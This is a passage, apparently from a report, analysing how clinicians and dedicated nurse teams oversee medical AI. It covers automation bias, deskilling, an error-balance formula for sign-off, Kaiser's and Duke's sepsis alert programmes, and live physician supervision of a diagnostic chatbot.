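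The Pakistani trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice would have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a separate simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, which suggests that flawed advice can do so, since incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below baseline. The Pakistani trial also had an error in every second case. Errors in a working system are presumably rarer, which may make them harder to catch, because a reviewer who has accepted 200 good outputs in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

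### Time and information

Reviewers in trials tend to have more time than reviewers in hospitals. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, asked 70 American physicians to work through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians averaged between ten and twelve minutes per case, while a doctor who signs drafts between appointments may have far less time.

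*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that earlier experiments disagree on whether time pressure makes reviewers defer more to AI, and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. People also seem to defer more when an output is harder to verify independently, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports. Extra review time may therefore achieve little if a doctor has to open four other screens to find the lactate result that contradicts a recommendation.

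Developers often add explanations to make checking easier, in line with the FDA's criterion of a reviewable recommendation, but explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with the displayed diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

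Citations have a similar problem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites the guidelines, textbooks and case reports it has retrieved. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answers and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

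The physicians also judged whether each source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started out right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions where no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. Still, the result is uncomfortable because these physicians checked the evidence, as a conscientious reviewer should, and it misled them.

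A warning about a particular output may be more useful than an explanation of it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three cases. The control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

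The physicians shown a benchmark figure and a traffic-light cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This preprint is encouraging, but the interval runs from a very small benefit to a large one, and the design doesn't separate the effects of the two cues.

The traffic light also relies on other models for part of the checking. These models are well suited to catching an error that researchers have planted, because they wouldn't necessarily make it themselves. They would be less useful for catching a mistake that language models tend to share, and a green light could then make the physician more confident in a wrong answer.

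### Freedom to disagree

A reviewer who spots an error still has to act on it, and overriding a tool can cause the reviewer problems, as in Toro-Tobon's thyroid example. Experiments with written cases leave out nearly all of this pressure, since no participant has a manager who tracks override rates or a patient who has already read the AI's report. Physicians in these experiments still defer to wrong advice. Deference could be worse in a hospital, although a real patient might make doctors more careful.

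Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians whose consultations had chatbot support with notes by physicians whose consultations didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as strong evidence that physicians did not copy directly from the chatbot. It is weaker evidence about whether they reviewed its output, because notes can look normal whether or not the physician caught the chatbot's mistakes.

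Hospitals can use the role specification to remove some of the pressure to accept outputs. They should require a written reason for both accepting and rejecting an output, or for neither. The protocol should also settle what happens after a disagreement. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes this as a particularly thorny issue. For the antibiotic draft, a sensible rule might be that the treating doctor's rejection is final and that a second opinion from a pharmacist is optional.

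### Making different mistakes

Clinician review is most valuable when the clinician and the AI system fail on different cases. Suppose the system is wrong on 5% of cases and a doctor working alone would be wrong on 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on 1% of cases. If the system mostly fails on cases that are hard for everyone, both will be wrong far more often.

The CORA study allows a rough test of whether physicians' mistakes are independent of the system's. Its published breakdown implies that CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and that the physicians were wrong in 215 before they saw its answers. If those mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions. They were both wrong in 44, presumably because some questions are hard for anyone. After the physicians saw CORA's answers, the number rose to 61. So their mistakes weren't fully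 independent of CORA's to begin with, and became less so once they had seen its answers.

Physicians can protect the independence of their judgment by committing to an opinion before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues compared this order with the reverse. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the system's analysis before giving their own. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them after reading its response.

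| Who produced the answer | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Clinicians who gave their own answer first | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The trial had no separate control group, so the figure for conventional resources comes from the clinician-first group's initial answers. Scores with AI were significantly higher than that figure in both orders. The difference between 82% and 85% wasn't significant, but the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

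This suggests that having physicians answer first does not protect them from bad advice without some downside. After physicians read the AI's response, scores for those practical decisions improved in 36% of clinician-first cases and got worse in 8%.

The AI system's answers weren't independent of the clinician's either. Researchers examined 58 cases and found that the system's list of diagnoses contained all three of the clinician's in 48% of cases when it was given the clinician's answer first, but in 3% when it wasn't. Telling the model to disregard the clinician's input didn't always work. If a clinician enters a suspected diagnosis and the system agrees, that agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem. It would be better for the software to produce and store its analysis before it receives the clinician's, and to show it only after the clinician has committed to an answer.

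### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer's ability to catch errors may also change as she gets used to the system. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks suspected polyps on live video. The endoscopist doesn't sign off each marker, but she needs the same skills as a reviewer because she has to dismiss false markers and find polyps the software missed.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They measured how often endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in examinations done without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% of 648 in the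 three months after. The 19 endoscopists were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The researchers suggest that people who get used to such support become less motivated and focused without it. However, the study was observational, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. A busier clinic might find fewer adenomas per patient for reasons unrelated to AI.

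A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. They counted the examinations in which endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
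|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was the improvement among inexperienced endoscopists while they had the software. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline, although endoscopists might have improved anyway over such a long period.

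The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish researchers tested endoscopists without AI who still used it on other days, whereas the Norwegians tested endoscopists who no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. That would only partly reassure hospitals, because clinicians who review AI outputs every day are in the same position as the Polish endoscopists. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. Some practice without AI seems reasonable, but nobody knows how much is needed.

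### When review reduces errors

A reviewer who catches most of an AI system's errors can still make the outputs worse overall if she also rejects correct ones. Suppose the system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that rejecting a wrong output always leads to a right decision, and rejecting a right output always leads to a wrong one. She corrects 30 errors, but if she rejects more than 30 of the 950 right outputs, or about 3%, she introduces more errors than she removes.

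| | She rejects 4% of right outputs | She rejects 2% of right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs she misses | 20 | 20 |
| Right outputs she rejects | 38 | 19 |
| Total errors after review | 58 | 39 |

Review increases the number of errors from 50 to 58 if clinicians wrongly reject 4% of correct outputs, but reduces it to 39 if they wrongly reject 2%. False rejections have a large effect because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one.

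In general, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right outputs that she rejects. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review reduces errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

For a reviewer who catches 60% of wrong outputs, this sets a limit on false rejections.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | She must reject fewer than |
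|---|---|
| 20% | 15% of right outputs |
| 5% | 3.2% of right outputs |
| 1% | 0.6% of right outputs |

A reviewer who was useful when the hospital bought the system can introduce more errors than she corrects after the developer improves it, even if her own skill has not declined.

The same calculation can be applied to Chanda and colleagues' data by treating the physicians as reviewers of CORA's answers. They reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong (34%) and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (10%). The physicians made 215 errors without CORA and 128 with it, but accepting every answer from CORA would have produced 92, so their review made its answers less accurate. The questions were multiple-choice and came from public benchmarks, and some may have appeared in CORA's training data, so the comparison could overstate CORA's accuracy.

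The formula weights all errors equally, but they rarely do equal harm. At 4% false rejections, the reviewer in the invented example removes 30 errors and adds 38. Her review is still worthwhile if the errors she removes are, on average, at least 1.27 times as harmful as the ones she adds. That could easily be true if she stops dangerous doses and her false rejections only delay a few routine tests. The condition can account for these differences if each side is multiplied by the average harm of the errors on that side.

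For sepsis alerts, the balance of harms may be reversed. In the hypothetical hospital above, 240 of 300 alerts in a month were false alarms. A reviewer with the same 60% and 4% rates would correctly dismiss 144 false alarms and wrongly dismiss alerts for two or three patients who had sepsis. The review would remove far more errors than it introduced, but a missed case of sepsis can kill someone, while a false alarm might mean an unnecessary blood test. The hospital needs to compare those harms before it decides who may dismiss an alert and how much checking must come first.

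Reviewing 1,000 outputs at two minutes each would take a doctor about 33 hours, or more than an hour for each of the 30 errors she catches.

### Whether to keep it

Several authors have concluded that hospitals and regulators rely too heavily on clinicians reviewing each output. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, summarises a *Lancet* viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that this oversight often becomes cursory approval, offering symbolic reassurance more than protection. They blame time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints, and add that a lone reviewer is badly placed to notice harms to particular groups of patients. They also say that many clinicians in low- and middle-income countries have too many patients for continuous human oversight to be realistic.

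Their alternatives include community-owned governance with the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The evidence on deference supports much of their account of the problem. But "symbolic" is too strong a word for clinician review in the CORA study, where physicians who started out right resisted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

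In their npj Digital Medicine commentary, van de Sande and colleagues are more hopeful about human judgement, provided that hospitals meet four conditions of knowledge, time, authority and ability to intervene. According to Duke Health, its framework builds in these conditions from procurement through to decommissioning, so that oversight doesn't depend on individual vigilance. The conditions make a useful checklist because someone can inspect each one. But they cover only the first three premises of the argument for sign-off, since a doctor could meet all four conditions and still make the same mistakes as the system.

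A more radical view is that adding a human can lower accuracy. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, while the model scored higher on its own. In Everett's trial, physicians with AI did roughly as well as the AI alone. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) observes that such results contradict the "fundamental theorem of informatics", the idea that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II argues that policymakers should reduce clinicians' role in overseeing medical AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

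These trials are a fair test of reasoning from a written case, but they are much less informative about the rest of a clinician's work. In Everett's vignettes, someone had already taken the history, examined the patient and selected the relevant results. In practice the clinician does all this and often knows things that never reach the record. Suppose the software drafts an order for penicillin, and the patient's daughter has just told the doctor about a severe reaction to it ten years ago. The doctor can catch this error even if she is no better at diagnosis than the model.

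This seems to be the best reason for keeping sign-off, and it also suggests where to use it. Review is most likely to help when the clinician has information the system lacks, when the outputs are often wrong, or when an error would be hard to reverse. The case for review is weaker when she looks at the same image or text as the model and has nothing to add. A doctor who signs off an AI consultation without meeting the patient also loses much of her advantage. For the antibiotic order, a good sign-off screen might prompt the doctor to confirm the patient's allergies and current condition, which she can check at the bedside, rather than to say whether she agrees with the model.

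Hospitals that keep sign-off should measure whether it works, which they can't do from the sign-off records alone. In the invented example with 4% false rejections, the records would show 68 rejections among 1,000 outputs. A manager might take that as proof of careful review, although 38 of those rejections were mistakes. The hospital would need a second clinician to recheck a random sample of both accepted and rejected outputs, without knowing which were which.

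## Dedicated monitoring teams between the alert and the bedside

A hospital can also have a dedicated nurse, often in another building, review alerts before the treating clinician is involved. The nurse receives the AI output, reads the patient's chart and contacts the bedside team if the case seems to need attention. The doctor hears about the patient from a colleague and never sees the raw alert. Two American programmes are documented well enough to follow step by step: Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor, which covers hospital wards, and Duke University's Sepsis Watch, which covers emergency departments. At a third health system, WellSpan, remote nurses assess sepsis alerts in a similar way, according to *Remote Response Team and Customized Alert Settings Help Improve Management of Sepsis* (2023) from AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality.

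The usual reason for adding this person is alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alerts because so many are false or repeated. Duke had previously sent pop-up warnings straight to frontline clinicians. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the pop-up fired more than 100 times a day for some patients and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Clinicians had nominally reviewed every notification that was cancelled.

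### Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor

Kaiser Permanente is a large non-profit health system. Its model scans the records of ward patients every hour and issues an alert if a patient has a high risk of deteriorating over the next 12 hours. Kaiser first tried the system in two hospitals, where physicians and rapid response nurses looked at the alerts themselves. (Rapid response nurses are critical care nurses who go to patients in trouble anywhere in the hospital.)

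When Kaiser extended the programme to 19 more hospitals, it removed the score displays from frontline clinicians' dashboards and put a remote nurse between the model and the rapid response team, according to Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020), in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*. Together with AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), their account gives the following sequence:

1. An alert appears on a dashboard that remote nurses watch day and night for all 21 hospitals.
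2. A remote nurse reads the patient's chart and decides whether to contact the rapid response nurse at that hospital.
3. The two nurses review the case together, and the rapid response nurse assesses the patient.
4. The rapid response nurse agrees a plan with the hospitalist, the physician in charge of the patient's ward care. The plan may involve more treatment, a move to intensive care or palliative care, depending partly on what the patient wants.
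5. The rapid response nurse records the assessment and the action taken within three hours of the alert.
6. The remote nurse goes back to the chart to check that all this happened.

In the last step, a person with no other patients to look after checks whether anyone acted on the alert, whereas a pop-up disappears once somebody clicks on it. AHRQ reports that rapid response nurses have consistently met the programme's process measures more than 90% of the time.

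The programme handles about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two per hospital per day. That is few enough for a nurse to read every chart properly. A remote team that received hundreds of alerts per shift would probably start clicking through them, just as the ward staff did.

### What the Kaiser evaluation measured

Kaiser's own researchers evaluated the programme as it spread across hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019, and published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared two groups of patients who reached the alert threshold: 15,487 where the system was running and 28,462 where it was not. Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020) gives the unadjusted figures.

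| Outcome | Programme running | Comparison patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days of an alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Admission to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Length of hospital stay | 6.7 days | 7.5 days |

The gap in mortality was 4.6 percentage points before adjustment for differences between the groups and 3.8 points after, with an adjusted relative risk of death of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). If the programme caused the whole adjusted difference, it prevented about one death for every 26 patients who triggered an alert. That would be a very large effect for a system that only directs staff's attention.

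The comparison wasn't randomised, though patients who would have triggered an alert are a much better comparison group than all ward patients. Because hospitals joined in stages, the comparison patients presumably came from earlier months on average, so general improvements in care could explain part of the gap if the adjustment didn't account for them. The intensive care figure is also ambiguous, because patients with an alert were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, and a patient who chooses comfort care may stay out of intensive care without being any healthier.

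Even if the programme caused the whole difference, nobody can tell how much of it came from the model. Each hospital that joined got the model, the remote nurses, rapid response nurses available at all hours, palliative care seven days a week, standard documentation and an oversight committee. For the comparison patients, the model was inactive and none of the new arrangements were in place. Separating the effects would take at least one more group, such as hospitals with the extra nurses and no model, or hospitals where the same alerts went straight to the ward.

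This may not matter much to a health system that plans to copy the entire programme. But a hospital that is thinking of buying a prediction model without changing its staffing can learn almost nothing from the Kaiser results about what to expect.

### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Duke's clinicians thought that most failures in sepsis treatment came from poor follow-up rather than missed detection. Patients often received some of the recommended tests and drugs but not the rest. Sepsis Watch, which Duke launched on 5 November 2018, therefore tracks treatment as well as predicting who will need it.

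A rapid response nurse carries a tablet that displays every adult in the emergency department as a coloured card. A deep learning model recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour, and a card turns red if the score is above 60%. A separate script checks every five minutes whether a patient already meets Duke's criteria for sepsis, in which case the card turns black. The nurse telephones the emergency physician about each red or black card. The physician decides whether to dismiss the alert, keep watching the patient or start treatment. If treatment starts, the nurse tracks its progress on the tablet for six hours and follows up on anything missing.

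Duke did not allow the nurse to diagnose or treat sepsis independently. At first she had to call about every flagged patient, so she filtered little, and her job was to deliver the alerts in a more useful form. Duke later dropped the requirement to call when the physician had clearly ruled sepsis out or already started treatment (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*).

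*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that on an average day about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and about 7 were at high risk. On those figures, a fixed rule that needs no machine learning would have produced around two-thirds of the calls. At the 60% threshold, only one in five red cards was correct.

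### The work nobody planned

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and her colleague Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied how Sepsis Watch fitted into the hospital at Duke. Their fieldwork included 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Elish wasn't a complete outsider, since she also co-wrote Duke's case study of the system. According to Data & Society, the research institute that published their report, the system broke existing working relationships, and nurses did most of the work of repairing them. This work was often hidden and undervalued.

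Much of the nurses' work involved dealing with physicians who outranked them. Nurses who had barely dealt with emergency physicians before now had to phone them and raise a possible diagnosis. According to Data & Society, the nurses learned the physicians' schedules and asked how they were to judge their mood. Nurses told Sandhu and colleagues in interviews that they also grouped several patients into one call and avoided calling around shift changes.

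Some physicians demanded to know why the algorithm had flagged a patient, which the software couldn't explain. According to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the nurses made a habit of reading the chart before they called so that they could defend the warning. The designers hadn't included this review in the workflow, but it now seems to be the most valuable part of the nurses' job, since a physician can do more with "a cough, a high lactate and no antibiotics yet" than with the algorithm's red card.

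A hospital that installed the software with only the official workflow would have gone without this work, and any estimate of the time each alert takes would have left it out.

Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven physicians. The nurses thought that the system was accurate and improved care, but the physicians were less convinced and described each call as an interruption that often contained nothing new. One physician complained that whenever they ordered blood cultures, a call from Sepsis Watch followed about an hour later. The complaint probably has some merit, because the model's inputs include actions that clinicians take when they suspect infection. Such an alert partly repeats the physician's own suspicion, much as the AI system in Everett's trial did when it was given the clinician's answer first.

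### Duke's outcome evidence

The evidence that Sepsis Watch improved care is much weaker than Kaiser's. In Duke's six months of baseline data, 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. Duke chose a before-and-after comparison because it had one site and a small group of trained nurses would have found it hard to treat some patients as if the system didn't exist. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists the study as completed, with 32,003 patients in a single group, but gives no results.

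The remaining evidence is mostly Duke's own account. *Sepsis Watch™*, from DIHI, the Duke institute that built the system, claims that compliance with the three-hour treatment bundle doubled during the pilot compared with the previous two years. It attributes the figures to Medicare, which has hospitals check a random selection of charts. Doubling the 51% baseline would exceed 100%, so the claim must rest on a different measure or group of patients.

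HIMSS's *Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis*, a promotional case study from a health technology association, reports that compliance at Duke University Hospital rose from 31% to 68%. It also claims that sepsis mortality across Duke's three hospitals fell from 8% to 5.5%. The study had no control group. If closer attention led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among patients with sepsis would fall even if no lives were saved.

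Elish and Watkins also suggest that the regular calls may have improved care by keeping sepsis in physicians' minds, whatever the app displayed, according to *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Royer's summary of their report. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues about having become more vigilant from imagining the Sepsis Watch team looking down from upstairs. Calls from a nurse about randomly chosen patients might have had some of the same effect, although physicians would presumably have soon stopped listening.

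### Where the programmes stand now

There seems to be no detailed public account of either programme from 2026. AHRQ described the Advance Alert Monitor as operating in 21 hospitals in June 2023. Duke Health's undated *Duke's Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED* reports that Sepsis Watch runs in the emergency departments of all three Duke hospitals, with plans to extend it to other wards and outside organisations. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model on data from Summa Health's emergency departments in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. Such a test can show whether the predictions are accurate at other sites, but the nurses have to build their working relationships again at each one.

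### The two role specifications

| | Advance Alert Monitor | Sepsis Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the score | Remote nurse | Rapid response nurse, on a tablet |
| Who validates the alert | Remote nurse from the chart, then the rapid response nurse at the bedside | Rapid response nurse from the chart, then the emergency physician |
| Who orders treatment | The patient's physician | The emergency physician |
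| Who follows up | Remote nurse checks that the response took place | Rapid response nurse tracks each treatment for six hours |
| Time limit | Response recorded within three hours of the alert | Three- and six-hour treatment targets once the physician agrees |
| Record | Standard entry in the chart by the rapid response nurse | Note in the chart for the next team if the patient is treated |

The most important difference is whether a nurse has seen the patient before telling a physician about the alert. At Kaiser, the rapid response nurse has been to the bedside, while the nurse who calls at Duke has usually seen only a screen. Duke's approach is reasonable in an emergency department, where a physician is already nearby, but it puts the nurse in a weak position if the physician disagrees.

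The time limits also start at different moments, Kaiser's at the alert and Duke's only when the physician decides to treat. Duke's limit therefore excludes any time spent trying to reach a busy physician, although its governance committee received weekly figures on how long patients waited in the first list.

### When the nurse believes the alert and the physician doesn't

Suppose a red card appears for a 70-year-old man with a cough and a slightly raised heart rate. The nurse reads his chart, notices his lactate has risen since the morning, and rings the physician. The physician has just examined him, thinks he has a flare-up of chronic lung disease, and says no.

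Under the Sepsis Watch protocol, the physician's decision is final, and the nurse moves the patient to the list of screened patients. She could suggest the watch list, but that also depends on the physician. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that when physicians say they aren't worried about sepsis, "I don't disagree with them", because they know the patient and she is looking at a computer screen. Another said it would be hard to push for antibiotics with physicians who didn't know her, and that being in the department would help. Published accounts of the programme describe no route for taking the case to a more senior physician.

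Deferring to the physician is often correct. The table below shows how 100 red cards might turn out. The first row follows from Duke's one-in-five figure, and the others are invented.

| | Patients with sepsis | Patients without |
|---|---|---|
| Red cards | 20 | 80 |
| Nurse believes the alert | 16 | 24 |
| Physician then disagrees with her | 4 | 18 |

The nurse and physician disagree about 22 patients, and the physician is right about 18 of them. If the nurse could insist on treatment, those 18 would get antibiotics they didn't need so that the other 4 could get them in time. But nearly one in five of the patients the physician dismisses has sepsis, and it would be odd to treat a group at that much risk as closed cases.

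A better rule would require a reassessment whenever there is disagreement. The physician's decision would stand for now, the patient would have a repeat lactate test and another examination within an hour, and the nurse could call a named senior physician if still worried after that. With these numbers, the rule would add 22 examinations per 100 red cards. It would also fit within the three hours that the international guideline allows for possible sepsis without shock.

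Kaiser's design handles the same disagreement somewhat better. The physician hears from a nurse who has examined the patient and already discussed the case with a colleague. The remote nurse will also check the chart later, so the physician can't let the matter drop. However, the remote nurse checks only that an evaluation took place, so a quick evaluation that reached the wrong conclusion would pass. AHRQ's account includes no rule for what to do if the nurse and the hospitalist still disagree.

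At Kaiser, a disagreement would also go unnoticed if the remote nurse dismissed an alert that the bedside nurse would have believed. The bedside nurse would never hear about the alert, because her dashboard no longer shows the scores.

### Staffing cost

Kaiser decided that each hospital needed the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses for this work. At 40 hours a week each, that keeps exactly one nurse on duty at all times, with no allowance for holidays or sickness. Across 21 hospitals, that is about 88 full-time posts, plus the remote nurses. The rapid response nurses also visit high-risk patients who haven't triggered an alert.

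The nursing time looks modest if the benefits are real. Kaiser's researchers estimated that the programme avoided 520 deaths a year, with a confidence interval from 209 to 831. The rapid response nurses' hours work out at about 350 per death avoided, or 880 at the low end of the interval. Few things hospitals do achieve as much for the staff time, even if the true effect is only a fraction of the estimate.

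A small hospital with two alerts a day would find a dedicated team harder to justify, because it would still need someone on duty all night. It could share a remote team with other hospitals, as Kaiser's do, or add the job to an existing role, as Duke did. Duke's nurses covered Sepsis Watch alongside their other work across the hospital. This avoids new posts, but the nurse holding the tablet may be resuscitating someone when a card turns red. Although Duke saved on nurses, it had already spent about 8,000 hours of staff time building and introducing the system, not counting the work of students and trainees.

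The cheapest option is to have no dedicated team. In the programme described in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, emergency department nurses receive the alert and decide whether to tell a physician, as they did for about 55% of alerts. The researchers chose nurses because they open charts more often, while a physician with 15 to 20 patients might never open the chart that displays the warning. This study too reports lower mortality after the system's introduction. No trial appears to compare this arrangement with a dedicated team, so the case for paying for a team rests on the alarm fatigue that hospitals have experienced without one.

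### Delay and single points of failure

Each additional person between the alert and the bedside adds delay. At Kaiser, the hourly scan and the three-hour limit could together take four of the 12 hours' warning, which still leaves a reasonable margin. Emergency departments have less time to respond to sepsis. Half of the patients in Duke's baseline group met the sepsis criteria within two hours of arrival. Yet nurses sometimes waited for more results until they felt confident enough to call, and one said it could take an hour or two to reach a physician who was busy with a resuscitation.

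A dedicated team therefore suits slow deterioration on a ward better than septic shock. For patients who may already be in shock, the protocol should probably send the alert to the nurse and the treating physician at the same time, even if that means some extra false alarms.

The design also concentrates risk. Sepsis Watch was available 99.34% of the time during its six-month pilot, which left about 29 hours without it. In one fault, the data stopped updating. This is probably the most dangerous kind of fault, because the nurse might see a normal-looking screen full of old information. Human failures are even harder to spot. If a remote nurse is tired or prone to automation bias, her mistakes affect every hospital she covers that night.

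Ward staff still take vital signs and can call for help without an alert, so the remote nurse is not the patient's only protection. This holds only if ward staff don't start relying on the remote team to watch the patient for them. Hospitals should have a second nurse recheck a sample of dismissed alerts and give wards a way to see the scores if the remote team is unavailable.

### Responsibility without authority

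The Duke nurse is responsible for getting treatment finished but can't order any of it. If a patient's second lactate test is missing, she has to find the right person and persuade them to act. At first she called a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on. Duke soon changed this so she could speak to the bedside nurse directly. This helped with treatments a physician had already ordered, but she still had to go back to the physician for anything new.

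The trial registration describes a planned second phase in which the rapid response team would place orders under a protocol for patients judged suitable for sepsis treatment. This seems like the right direction, provided the orders are limited to what the nurse can judge from a chart. A blood culture or lactate test does little harm if she is wrong, and would give the physician better information when the two disagree. Antibiotics and large volumes of fluid are riskier, and it helps to examine the patient first, so there is a good case for leaving them to the physician at the bedside.

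## Supervising an AI system that talks with patients

At Kaiser Permanente and Duke, staff receive the AI outputs and do all the talking with patients. Some newer AI systems interview the patient directly, choose their own follow-up questions and propose a diagnosis, and the supervising clinician is responsible for that work.

Doctors have long supervised other people who talk with patients, but there is no standard method. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes three arrangements for American nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who are not doctors but can diagnose and treat many conditions. Some practise independently. Others have a written agreement with a physician, which sets the limits of their practice and may provide for audits of their charts or prescriptions. Others work under direct supervision,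 where a physician delegates particular tasks and stays more closely involved. Senior doctors also supervise trainees, partly to prepare them to work unsupervised.

One clinic can use several of these arrangements at once. At the primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, nurse practitioners see patients without direct oversight, while residents (doctors in training) must agree on the final plan with an attending physician, a senior doctor. In 2025 the practice also tried out an AI system that needed its own supervisor.

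### Live supervision

The system was AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, which Google built on its Gemini language models. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report that 100 adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, then summarised what it had understood so that they could correct any mistakes. It then presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss with the doctor.

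A physician watched every chat live on a video call in which the patient shared their screen. Seven internal medicine specialists took turns in this role, with their own cameras and microphones off. Their instructions were to interrupt the chat in any of four situations:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others
- significant distress related to the AI interaction
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
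- a request from the patient to stop

When the chat ended, the supervisor spoke with the patient on the same call to address concerns and correct any errors. The researchers also paused recruitment after the first ten patients to review all the study data, including the transcripts.

No supervisor stopped a chat, but supervisors added something in three cases. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The study later appeared in The Lancet. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* gives slightly different figures for that version, with no stops in 98 chats, one hallucination and five clinical clarifications. The supervisors' remarks may have been classified differently in the two versions.

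These remarks are arguably more informative than the absence of stops. A patient who waits several days for an appointment needs to know which symptoms shouldn't wait, and in at least one chat a physician had to make that clearer. Supervisors also had less reason to interrupt because a physician who will speak to the patient in ten minutes can let a small error pass for now. So the study doesn't show that AMIE could have managed without supervisors.

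### What zero stops in 100 chats can show

Under the rule of three, if an event hasn't occurred in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. For 100 chats without a stop, that bound is 3%.

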